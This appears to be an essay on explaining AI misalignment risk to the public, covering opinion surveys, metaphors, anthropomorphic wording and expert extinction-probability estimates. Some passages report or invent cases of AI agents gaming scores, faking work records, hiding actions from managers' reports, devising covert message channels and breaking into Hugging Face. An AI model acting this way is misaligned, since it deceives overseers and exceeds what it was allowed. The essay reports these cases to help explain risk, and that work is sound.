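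Seismic wants the public to press for AI regulation, and it designed the survey partly to find the people most likely to do so. It sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes. One promising group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", used AI a lot, took part in protests more than most and worried about their own jobs. Another, the "World Guardians", felt fairly safe at work but worried about future generations. These groups describe what people care about, which is useful to a campaigner, but they don't show how much people understand. For example, a heavy user of AI may know no more than anyone else about how AI is trained.

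A survey carried out with Seismic in Sweden (Futurion, 2026) found Swedes more negative about AI than people in the five countries surveyed earlier. They were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment, and health care was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help. The Swedish survey took place a year after the others, so Swedes may be more pessimistic than people in those countries, or opinion may have worsened everywhere in the meantime.

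American polls show opinion of AI getting worse. TechSpot (2026) reports that 52% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Familiarity with AI rose in every age group over the same period, but this has not made people more comfortable with it.

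Even so, concern is often mild. In Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a survey of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, 37% worried about AI only a little and 19% not at all. These results are compatible with Pew's figures, because someone who is slightly worried and not at all excited counts as more concerned than excited.

People also tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% put the risk to society in the top two of five levels, while 24% put the risk to themselves that high. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found that, out of 16 concerns, participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Scams are related to cyber misuse, and authoritarian control is one form of concentration of power, so a speaker can explain either risk by starting from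 a familiar worry. Goal misalignment has no such everyday counterpart among people's worries.

According to a forum post, Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36%. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, describe this concern as "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's own. Seismic questioned people only in June 2025, so its survey alone could not show a fall. The claim needs checking against an earlier survey that asked the same question before anyone repeats it.

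A gap as large as the one in the forum post can appear without anyone changing their mind. Verasight, a polling company, asked the same 1,509 Americans two similar questions in the summer of 2025. *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% were concerned about AI dominating humans, while *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% were concerned about losing human oversight. Without the people who were only "somewhat" concerned, the figures drop to 41% and 58%. A campaigner could accurately quote 85% from this survey, and a sceptic could accurately quote 41%.

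### Writing an explanation and testing it

The surveys and interviews point to beliefs that an explanation of goal misalignment should address. Some people think AI is dangerous only if it is conscious or hostile, some think harm requires a bad user, and some think a programmer can simply remove the fault. These beliefs can lead to poor decisions. For example, a manager who thinks only bad users cause harm might check who logs in to an AI agent but never what it does.

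The belief about consciousness is the hardest to handle. In the FrameWorks Institute's focus groups and interviews, some people argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over, but they seemed reassured when they heard that it has no consciousness. The institute counts this as a success because it wants people to see that humans control AI and can stop it from treating poor and minority communities unfairly. To someone explaining goal misalignment, however, one misunderstanding seems to have replaced another, because training can reward the wrong behaviour whether or not the system is conscious.

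The mental models method measures lay beliefs against an expert account, so it works best when experts share one account. Radon experts agree about how the gas behaves, but experts on AI bias and experts on misalignment might correct the same person in opposite directions, and each group would say it had improved the person's understanding. The method can still work if its users keep to steps that both groups accept and say where the groups disagree.

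An explanation on these lines might read as follows:

> Developers train an AI agent by scoring its attempts and strengthening whatever scores well. If the score leaves out something that matters, the agent can learn to score well while doing the job badly. This can happen even if the agent is not conscious, dislikes no one and is not being misused. The harm depends on what the agent has access to and how soon someone notices. This already happens on a small scale, but experts disagree about whether it could ever lead to a catastrophe.

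To test whether readers have understood an explanation, a researcher should give them a case it didn't mention. Suppose a hospital trains an AI agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent does so by marking patients as "no longer interested" when they miss a single phone call.

| Question | Answer that shows understanding | Belief that a wrong answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agent be conscious or hostile for this to happen? | No. It has only learned that removing patients improves its score. | AI is dangerous only if it turns against people. |
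| Must someone have hacked or misused the agent? | No. The hospital used it as planned. | Harm always has a human culprit. |
| Could a more capable agent with the same score make things worse? | Yes. It might find more ways to shorten the list without treating anyone. | A cleverer system will know what people really meant. |
| What could the hospital change? | It could count patients treated, stop the agent from removing names, or have staff check removals. | A programmer can delete the bad rule, or nobody can do anything. |

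None of these questions is about whether AI is dangerous overall. A sceptic who expects hospitals to catch such errors quickly can get all four right. Ines, the pharmacist who left a talk expecting disaster, might get the first one wrong. Researchers should ask people to explain their answers, since anyone can guess yes or no. They should also give the same case to a comparison group that has read something unrelated. They can ask separately how likely people think serious harm is.

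Opinion questions can't test understanding, because people disagree with statements for many reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines reactions to the widely used statement that ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people may reject the comparison and still think AI is a large risk. Agreement about the danger also doesn't settle what people want done. When Engagious (2026) tested messages in the United States, respondents supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

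The FrameWorks Institute tried to measure understanding directly in a pilot survey of 250 people. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI is only as good as the data it is given". After some unrelated questions, they read one of five short definitions of AI and rated the nine statements again. Their answers improved on average, and 21% said their understanding had changed.

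The improvement is hard to interpret. Everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. One of the statements, that AI searches for patterns in data, nearly repeats the definitions. Philosophers still dispute whether AI can develop a consciousness, so a changed answer on that statement shows agreement with the FrameWorks Institute and not necessarily a better grasp of the facts. The institute's researchers ran this and their other tests between 2022 and 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

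Their larger experiments give better evidence about what to explain. Defining AI did not seem to be enough for people to grasp that it can be biased. Explaining how society produces the data that AI learns from worked better, and helped people see how the results could harm particular groups. This supports explaining how a harm comes about instead of only defining the technology, at least for bias.

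Battiston and colleagues combined a simple comprehension check with measures of persuasion and mobilisation. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI, automation and the economy, or to read nothing. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, but could reread it as often as they liked. The researchers report that 58.7% of respondents made no mistakes. If that share includes the 3,304 people who read nothing, as seems likely from the study's other sample sizes, about 42% of readers answered everything correctly on the first try.

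The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0 points. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. The effects were roughly twice as large among people who made few mistakes. Careful reading may have made the statements more persuasive, but careful readers may also be easier to persuade for other reasons. Knowing more about AI beforehand made no clear difference.

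Persuading people did not make them more likely to act. The researchers offered everyone a choice of petitions on Change.org, and 45% of those who had read nothing said they would sign one. The pessimistic statement did not change that share significantly, while the optimistic and balanced statements lowered it by 3.0 and 3.5 points. Across the whole sample, only about 3% went on to sign. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

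Some people quit the survey when they reached the comprehension check, and they tended to be younger, poorer and less educated than those who continued. Reweighting the sample to account for this left the main results intact, but it cannot reveal what the people who quit had failed to understand. Someone testing an explanation of goal misalignment would do better to let people continue after a wrong answer and record what they got wrong.

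## Metaphors, stories and human-like language

Explaining goal misalignment step by step takes time, so a speaker with only a minute will probably compare AI to something familiar. A *metaphor* can work as a short explanation because listeners already know how the familiar thing behaves and can apply that knowledge to AI. They also apply the parts that don't fit, and because they do this silently, the speaker may never find out.

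### What a metaphor carries over

People take ideas from a metaphor about what to do, as well as about how something works. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of "refugee flood", a common phrase in Europe. People hold back floods with barriers, so fences start to look like the obvious response, and the metaphor leaves out what the refugees are fleeing.

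In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) studied two metaphors for crime, a virus and a wild beast. They first asked 28 people about a literal virus or beast threatening a city. People who imagined a virus wanted to trace its source, develop a vaccine and teach residents how to avoid it. People who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and cage or kill it. The choice of metaphor can also matter in practice. Thibodeau and Boroditsky retell a case in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months. The police had information that could have prevented some of the attacks, but they saw their job as a hunt and kept the information secret so that they could set traps.

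According to *From tools to thieves* (2025), the metaphors people choose for AI can reveal beliefs they would find hard to put into words. Asking an audience to finish the sentence "AI is like..." is therefore an easy way to find out what they already think.

### AI as a tool, an organism or an adversary

Speakers often describe AI as a tool, an organism that developers grow, or an adversary. Each metaphor describes part of the problem of goal misalignment and suggests a different policy.

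| Metaphor | What it gets right | What it gets wrong | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | People make AI, decide where to use it and should answer for the results. It can do harm without being conscious. | A hammer stays where its owner leaves it. An AI agent can take steps that nobody asked for. | Train users, punish misuse and make manufacturers liable for defects. |
| Grown organism | Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they can't just find the bad rule and delete it. | Living things evolved to survive and reproduce. Developers choose how to train a model, and can copy it, retrain it or switch it off. | Restrict what developers may grow, and test it before release. |
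| Adversary | A capable agent may find a way round an obstacle, so safety checks must still work when it does. | An adversary opposes us on purpose. An agent can do harm just by pursuing a badly chosen score. | Contain and monitor AI, or build a stronger one first. |

The tool metaphor fits the July incident poorly, because no user told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. It also reinforces the common assumption that any harm must be the user's fault. A car with faulty brakes is a better comparison than a hammer, because it can hurt people even when it is driven properly, and most people accept that the manufacturer is responsible.

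Breeding is probably the most useful version of the organism metaphor. Breeders who selected pugs for their flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, much as developers can get traits they didn't want when a training score leaves out something important. The comparison also reminds listeners that people choose which traits to select for. A speaker who says only that AI is "grown" may leave them thinking that nobody is responsible for how it turned out.

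The adversary metaphor is the best of the three at conveying persistence. Anyone who thought of OpenAI's agents as opponents would have expected them to find a new way to exchange messages after OpenAI closed the old ones. But because of science fiction, many people picture a machine that hates them, and neither account of the July incident describes anything like hatred. The metaphor also supports opposite policies. A legislator who thinks of AI as an enemy may want it locked up, or may want her own country to build the most powerful one first.

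### Whether metaphors change what people want done

Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether a metaphor affects people's policy preferences. They gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Students who read about a beast were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, while those who read about a virus put more emphasis on poverty and education.

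In later online experiments, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" made a difference. The word affected which information people chose to look at next if it came in the first sentence, but had no effect if it came in the last. When asked what had influenced them, people cited the crime figures. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the same researchers found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

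Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found that calling crime a beast or a virus had no effect on which measures people preferred. They ran four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States. They added a version that simply called crime a "problem", which the original experiments had lacked. They asked people to rank five measures against crime and counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for people who read the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the wording. In the two experiments that asked for people's views before and after reading, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands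 and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that opinion had shifted on one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, Americans had rated these programmes at 59 in 2011 but only 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, they found the metaphor's effect in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one with 526 people. Reclassifying answers after seeing them is a weak defence, because it gives researchers a second chance to find what they expected. Better evidence came from a further experiment in which 521 participants chose only between street patrols and education, and the metaphor again made a difference.

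Even the effects that Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported earlier were small by the usual standards. If opinion were otherwise evenly divided, effects of that size would change the choices of roughly 15 people in every 100, which could still matter in a close vote. None of these experiments was about AI. One guess is that metaphors might influence people more on AI than on crime, because most people have thought about AI much less.

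### The machine, tool and companion experiment

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to one of four groups in November 2024. Three groups each watched a different video of about five minutes, and the fourth watched no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and account of how models learn from data.

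Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers grouped the capacities by how people's ratings of them were correlated.

| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
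| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like language models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each but didn't change ratings of physiological ones. The overall effect remained when the researchers excluded five capacities the video had mentioned. But viewers still rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, so most of them did not come to see a chatbot as a person.

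The machine and tool videos did not change beliefs about language models' mental capacities, but both made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. People who saw the tool video also trusted the models' output more than those who saw the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31), with the other two groups in between. Calling AI a tool to calm fears about conscious machines may therefore encourage people to rely on it.

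Watching any video also raised people's average confidence in their ratings of mental capacities from 4.47 to 4.95. It is hard to say whether their calibration improved, because experts disagree about some of the right answers.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect on beliefs. They also had people answer eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was sometimes wrong and sometimes contradicted itself. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the choice of video made no clear overall difference. Contradictions reduced agreement from 85% to 62%. Among people who had seen the machine video, agreement fell further, from 87% to 57%.

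People were no better at resisting Theta when it was wrong but consistent. This is not surprising, because the questions were hard, but it suggests that the machine metaphor helps people notice sloppy answers more than false ones. A misaligned agent that gave a consistent account of its work might still fool them. The experiment measured only the immediate effects of one video, and the answers had no serious consequences.

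### FrameWorks' echo and amplifier

The FrameWorks Institute has tested metaphors for AI on more people, though mainly to explain bias. In December 2022, it tried seven metaphors, including steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves, in interviews with 50 people. It also ran three survey experiments, with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 US adults. Most participants read one short message for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, while a comparison group read nothing.

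The institute now recommends two metaphors. AI *echoes* society's biases because people train it on data that contain them, and it *amplifies* those biases by applying them quickly and on a large scale. Reading an echo message led to 1.75% more agreement that biased generative AI causes harm than reading nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. A version that also included the claim that AI serves people in power raised agreement by 6.5%. An amplifier message led to a drop of about 4% in the belief that AI is unbiased.

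It is unclear how much the metaphors themselves contributed, because the echo messages also explained that AI finds patterns in data, has no consciousness and depends on people at every stage. The same explanation in plain words might have changed readers' answers just as much. The institute tested each of 32 messages on several outcomes, so a few probably looked successful by chance.

Alongside these metaphors, the FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and only then adding that it isn't conscious. It advises speakers to describe the people who choose the data, design the system and interpret the results, and to present AI as a matter of power and justice, with concrete examples. The institute warns that listeners who hear the "echo" metaphor may blame individual programmers for the bias unless the speaker makes clear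 that it comes from society. It also warns that people told that AI lacks human awareness may conclude that it is free of human error too.

An echo is a poor metaphor for goal misalignment. It returns whatever sound went in, so people may think that better data would solve the problem. Better data would not have helped in a case where an agent was supposed to recreate a program but copied the original instead, which earned it a high reward.

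One of the institute's stories would work better if speakers corrected it. In it, health insurers use AI to decide which patients need extra care, based on how much each has spent on care before. Black families have often had less money to spend, and the institute writes that AI therefore labels Black patients "high risk" and excludes them from extra care. The label seems backwards, because low spending would normally make patients look healthy, so the software would rate them as low risk and offer them nothing extra.

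Told that way, the story illustrates misalignment without involving robots. The insurer wanted to find sick people but measured spending, which was easier to count. Nobody had to misuse the software or wish the patient harm. The error in the original also shows that a story can leave people rightly concerned about an injustice but wrong about how to fix it.

### "Wants", "deceives" and "escapes"

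Speakers also use human terms for AI without thinking of them as metaphors. They say that an agent *wants* a high score, *deceives* a scorer or *escapes* from a test. Critics object that this language assumes what needs to be proved. For example, an observer may call an agent's false report deception, then treat that label as evidence of a deceitful mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, argues that people should not make claims about a system's mind based on its behavior without adequate evidence.

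*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier work on ape language. It accepts that human-like language is sometimes reasonable but proposes a test for "deception". An agent must mislead someone with false information while privately keeping track of the truth. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle does not meet this test if it never had the right one. OpenAI's agents come closer, because they faked records of their work and wrote in their reasoning about how to fool the scorer.

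The main defence of human terms is that they help people predict what an agent will do. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as if it had goals and beliefs in order to predict what it will do next. Chess players do this when they say that a computer "wants" to trade queens. *Trilemma* reports that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of its work can forecast the second half far better than someone who doesn't. It doesn't claim that the agent has a human's mental states, and it concedes that an agent's written reasoning is often not enough to determine what the agent believes at a given moment.

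The forecast depends on choosing the right goal, which can be hard even after the agents have acted. OpenAI, for example, disagreed with Wijk and colleagues about what the July agents were trying to achieve. A speaker can reduce the danger of a word like "wants" by treating it as a guess about future behaviour that later evidence may disprove.

"Escapes" is harder to defend. It conveys that an agent got beyond the limits of a test, but it also suggests a prisoner who wants to be free. "Reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed" is longer but equally informative.

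Both sides often assume that these choices affect what the public thinks. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without human terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

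When the results for the two technologies were combined, the wording made little or no difference to people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control or how well safety testing works. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, and they used more human terms to describe a chatbot.

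These results may differ from those of Chen and colleagues because the companion video made a claim about what language models are, while Hou and colleagues changed only the vocabulary of the same articles. The two studies suggest that what a speaker claims matters more than whether she says "thinks" or "computes". Years of hearing human-like language could still have an effect that wouldn't show up in a single session. The articles were also neutral introductions, so human terms may matter more in a story about an AI that breaks rules.

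### One explanation in two vocabularies

Here is an invented case of misalignment, first in intentional language:

> A parcel company tells an AI agent to reduce complaints. The agent wants the number of complaints to fall and doesn't care whether parcels arrive. It realises that fewer people will complain if they can't find the form, so it hides the form. It then deceives the manager by leaving this out of its report. If she puts the form back, the agent will try something else.

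The same case in mechanical language:

> A parcel company uses an AI agent to reduce complaints. Developers trained it by strengthening any behaviour that lowered the number of complaints, without measuring whether parcels arrived. Moving the complaint form to an obscure page lowered the number, so training made that behaviour more likely. Managers reversed the changes they read about in the agent's reports, so training also favoured reports that omitted those changes. If the company restores the form but still scores the agent by the number of complaints, training will probably produce other behaviour that lowers the number.

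The intentional version is shorter and makes it easier to predict what the agent might do next, but listeners may imagine a spiteful or conscious machine and blame it instead of the people who chose the score. The mechanical version shows those people what to change, but it has more steps to follow, and listeners may miss how persistent the agent could be. They may also think that new tricks can appear only during training, although OpenAI's agents worked out new ones during a test. A speaker with time for only one version could use the intentional one and add that the company chose to count complaints instead of parcels.

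## Probabilities and disagreement among experts

Listeners who understand how AI could cause a catastrophe will probably ask how likely one is. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can do the same for human extinction, so a figure such as "5%" is a measure of how strongly somebody believes it will happen. The companies that New York councillors questioned in October 2026 could not give a figure, but many researchers have given estimates, which range from almost zero to near certainty.

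### What a single figure leaves out

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster to distinguish a forecast from the confidence it deserves. If she has been right 19 times out of 20 when predicting sun, her listeners know how far to trust her the next time she predicts it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% has no such record by which others could judge how much confidence the estimate deserves.

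The same percentage can also refer to very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) gives two estimates of 10% a few sentences apart. One, from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, is the chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade. The other, from an MIT study of 272 experts, is the chance that AI causes more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. Killing everyone would mean over 8,000 times as many deaths as killing a million people, and cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts also counted civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, and judged each of 18 risks more than 10% likely to cause one.

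An estimate's time span is just as easily lost. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary above it gives the period as "this decade", which could mean little more than three years. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century, while a risk of 10% over a century is only about 1% per decade.

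Other researchers attach conditions to their estimates or leave out the time span, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two more estimates alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

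### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can ask every respondent the same question in the same words. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

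Other groups saw slightly different questions. When Grace and colleagues asked about the same outcome "within the next 100 years", the median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%. When they asked about that outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. The higher figures are odd, because a catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

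AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of 1,489 researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

These figures describe only the people who answered. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% responded, down from 15% in 2023. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect sample would consist of AI experts with no special skill at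 forecasting.

We can't infer from a high estimate what a researcher worries about most or wants done. Portfolio cites a separate survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In its survey, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 34% chose faster progress while another 34% chose slower.

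*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same survey question and warns that the answers probably reflect published expert polls. A speaker who cites the models as well as the researchers may therefore be counting the same opinions twice.

### Ten experts and two averages

The gap between a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% can confuse people who think of an "average" as one thing. Suppose ten experts estimate the risk of extinction at 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%. The median, or middle of the list, is 5%, and the mean, or total divided by ten, is 16.2%. From the same ten answers, one speaker can truthfully say that the typical expert puts the risk at 5%, and another that experts put it at 16% on average, although no expert gave that figure.

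The median shows what a typical expert thinks. It would stay at 5% even if the most worried expert said 99%, while the mean would rise to 18.6%. But a listener who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean as her own estimate. Nearly half the total risk in that estimate comes from the possibility that the most worried expert is right.

Medians can also exaggerate a change. If the two experts who said 5% both said 10% the following year, the median would double while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 17.2%. People asked for a probability often choose a round number, so something similar may have happened between AI Impacts' last two surveys. A writer could defensibly say either that researchers' estimates have doubled or that they have hardly moved.

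Some journalists confuse the mean with the median. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives 5% as the mean of the 2023 answers, which is less than a third of the actual mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that gave 5% as researchers' estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered disempowerment, so these headlines present fears of a permanent loss of control, with most people still alive, as predictions of extinction.

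### "If development proceeds unimpeded"

Adding a condition to a question about risk can change an expert's answer even when the expert's views stay the same. Suppose an expert called Tomas thinks there is a 40% chance that companies will develop AI without outside interference. He puts the risk of extinction at 20% in that case and at 2% if governments step in. His overall estimate is 40% of 20% plus 60% of 2%, which comes to 9.2%. He should say about 9% if someone asks how likely extinction is, but 20% if they ask how likely it is *if development proceeds unimpeded*.

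Kestin and Soares took their question from the 2023 survey but told their Harvard audience to assume that companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They acknowledge that this may have raised the audience's estimates, so it would be misleading to compare them with the researchers' 5% without mentioning this assumption.

Leaving out the condition can also mislead people in the other direction. A legislator might hear Tomas's 9% and conclude that the danger is too small to justify regulation, even though his figure is that low because he expects governments to act. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader replied to Hanania that some optimistic forecasts surely assume governments will restrict the technology.

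Experts' estimates also depend on how fast they expect AI to progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. Two experts could agree on both figures and still give very different overall estimates because one expects faster progress.

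### Words, frequencies and framing

Speakers who distrust percentages often use words instead. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers cannot easily tell whether that means 2% or 40%.

American intelligence analysts ran into the same problem in 1951, when they wrote in a report that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ran from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

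Defining probability terms in advance does not ensure that people understand them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, understood sentences containing such terms. People took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought their readings closer to the official meaning.

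This finding probably applies to AI too, since the IPCC's statements also concern a future that will happen only once. If so, people who hear that extinction is "very unlikely" may think it more probable than the speaker does. The same phrase can also cover very different low probabilities, since both 2% and 9% are "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

Natural frequencies, which are counts such as "8 out of 1,000", are harder to apply to AI risks. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested them in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) with problems such as estimating how likely a woman with a positive screening result is to have breast cancer. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy women. In natural frequencies, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of them test positive,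 as do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer, or about 8%. People solved 16% of such problems when they saw percentages and 46% when they saw frequencies.

The format works because it refers to women whom somebody could count. "In 5 out of 100 worlds like ours, AI kills everyone" has the same form, but nobody has observed 100 worlds. Listeners might find the figure easier to picture but also think it is based on data. A speaker can honestly count researchers instead, and say that 51 out of every 100 who answered AI Impacts' survey put the chance at 10% or more. She should also make clear that 51% is not the chance of a disaster.

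People may also misunderstand what a percentage for a single event refers to. For *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer and colleagues asked passers-by in five cities what that phrase meant. New York was the only city where most people gave the meteorologists' answer, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Someone could similarly take a 5% risk of extinction to mean that 5% of people will die.

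Describing the same facts positively or negatively can lead people to different decisions. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a study of two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival than radiation, but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after the operation. Among people who read how many patients survived at each stage, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read how many died. The wording affected experienced doctors as much as patients.

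"A 95% chance of avoiding extinction" may likewise sound better than "a 5% chance of extinction", but the lung cancer study is only a rough guide because its patients were choosing between two defined treatments with known death rates. For AI, the positive wording may also be misleading, because the remaining 95% includes disasters that stop short of extinction. Survey results can also be framed either way. In 2023, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

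The largest effect of question format comes from a study of AI risk itself. Grace and colleagues recount that Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates how large the existential risk from AI was, and the answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower estimates when they saw example odds of other rare events. The examples may have helped them think about small probabilities, or may just have suggested that a small number was expected. Because nobody knows the true risk, nobody can say which group was better calibrated.

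### Ways of presenting disagreement

A speaker who reports expert opinion has to choose how much of the disagreement to show. The first two examples in the table use AI Impacts' December 2024 results, for which Hanania gives the quartiles. The other two come from a Forecasting Research Institute project described below.

| Presentation | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The median researcher said 10%. | About a quarter said 1% or less, and about a quarter said 25% or more. |
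| Range | The middle half of researchers said between 1% and 25%. | Who gave the high and low answers, and why |
| Named camps | Worried specialists said 20%, and sceptical forecasters said 0.12%. | How many experts belong to each camp, and what everyone else thinks |
| Reasons | They disagree mainly about how soon AI could do such harm. | How far apart their estimates are |

An average is the easiest figure to remember, but it can hide differences between groups. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people who have predicted events accurately over short periods. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. IDM reports that the tournament put the chance "near 3 per cent",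 which leaves out the superforecasters.

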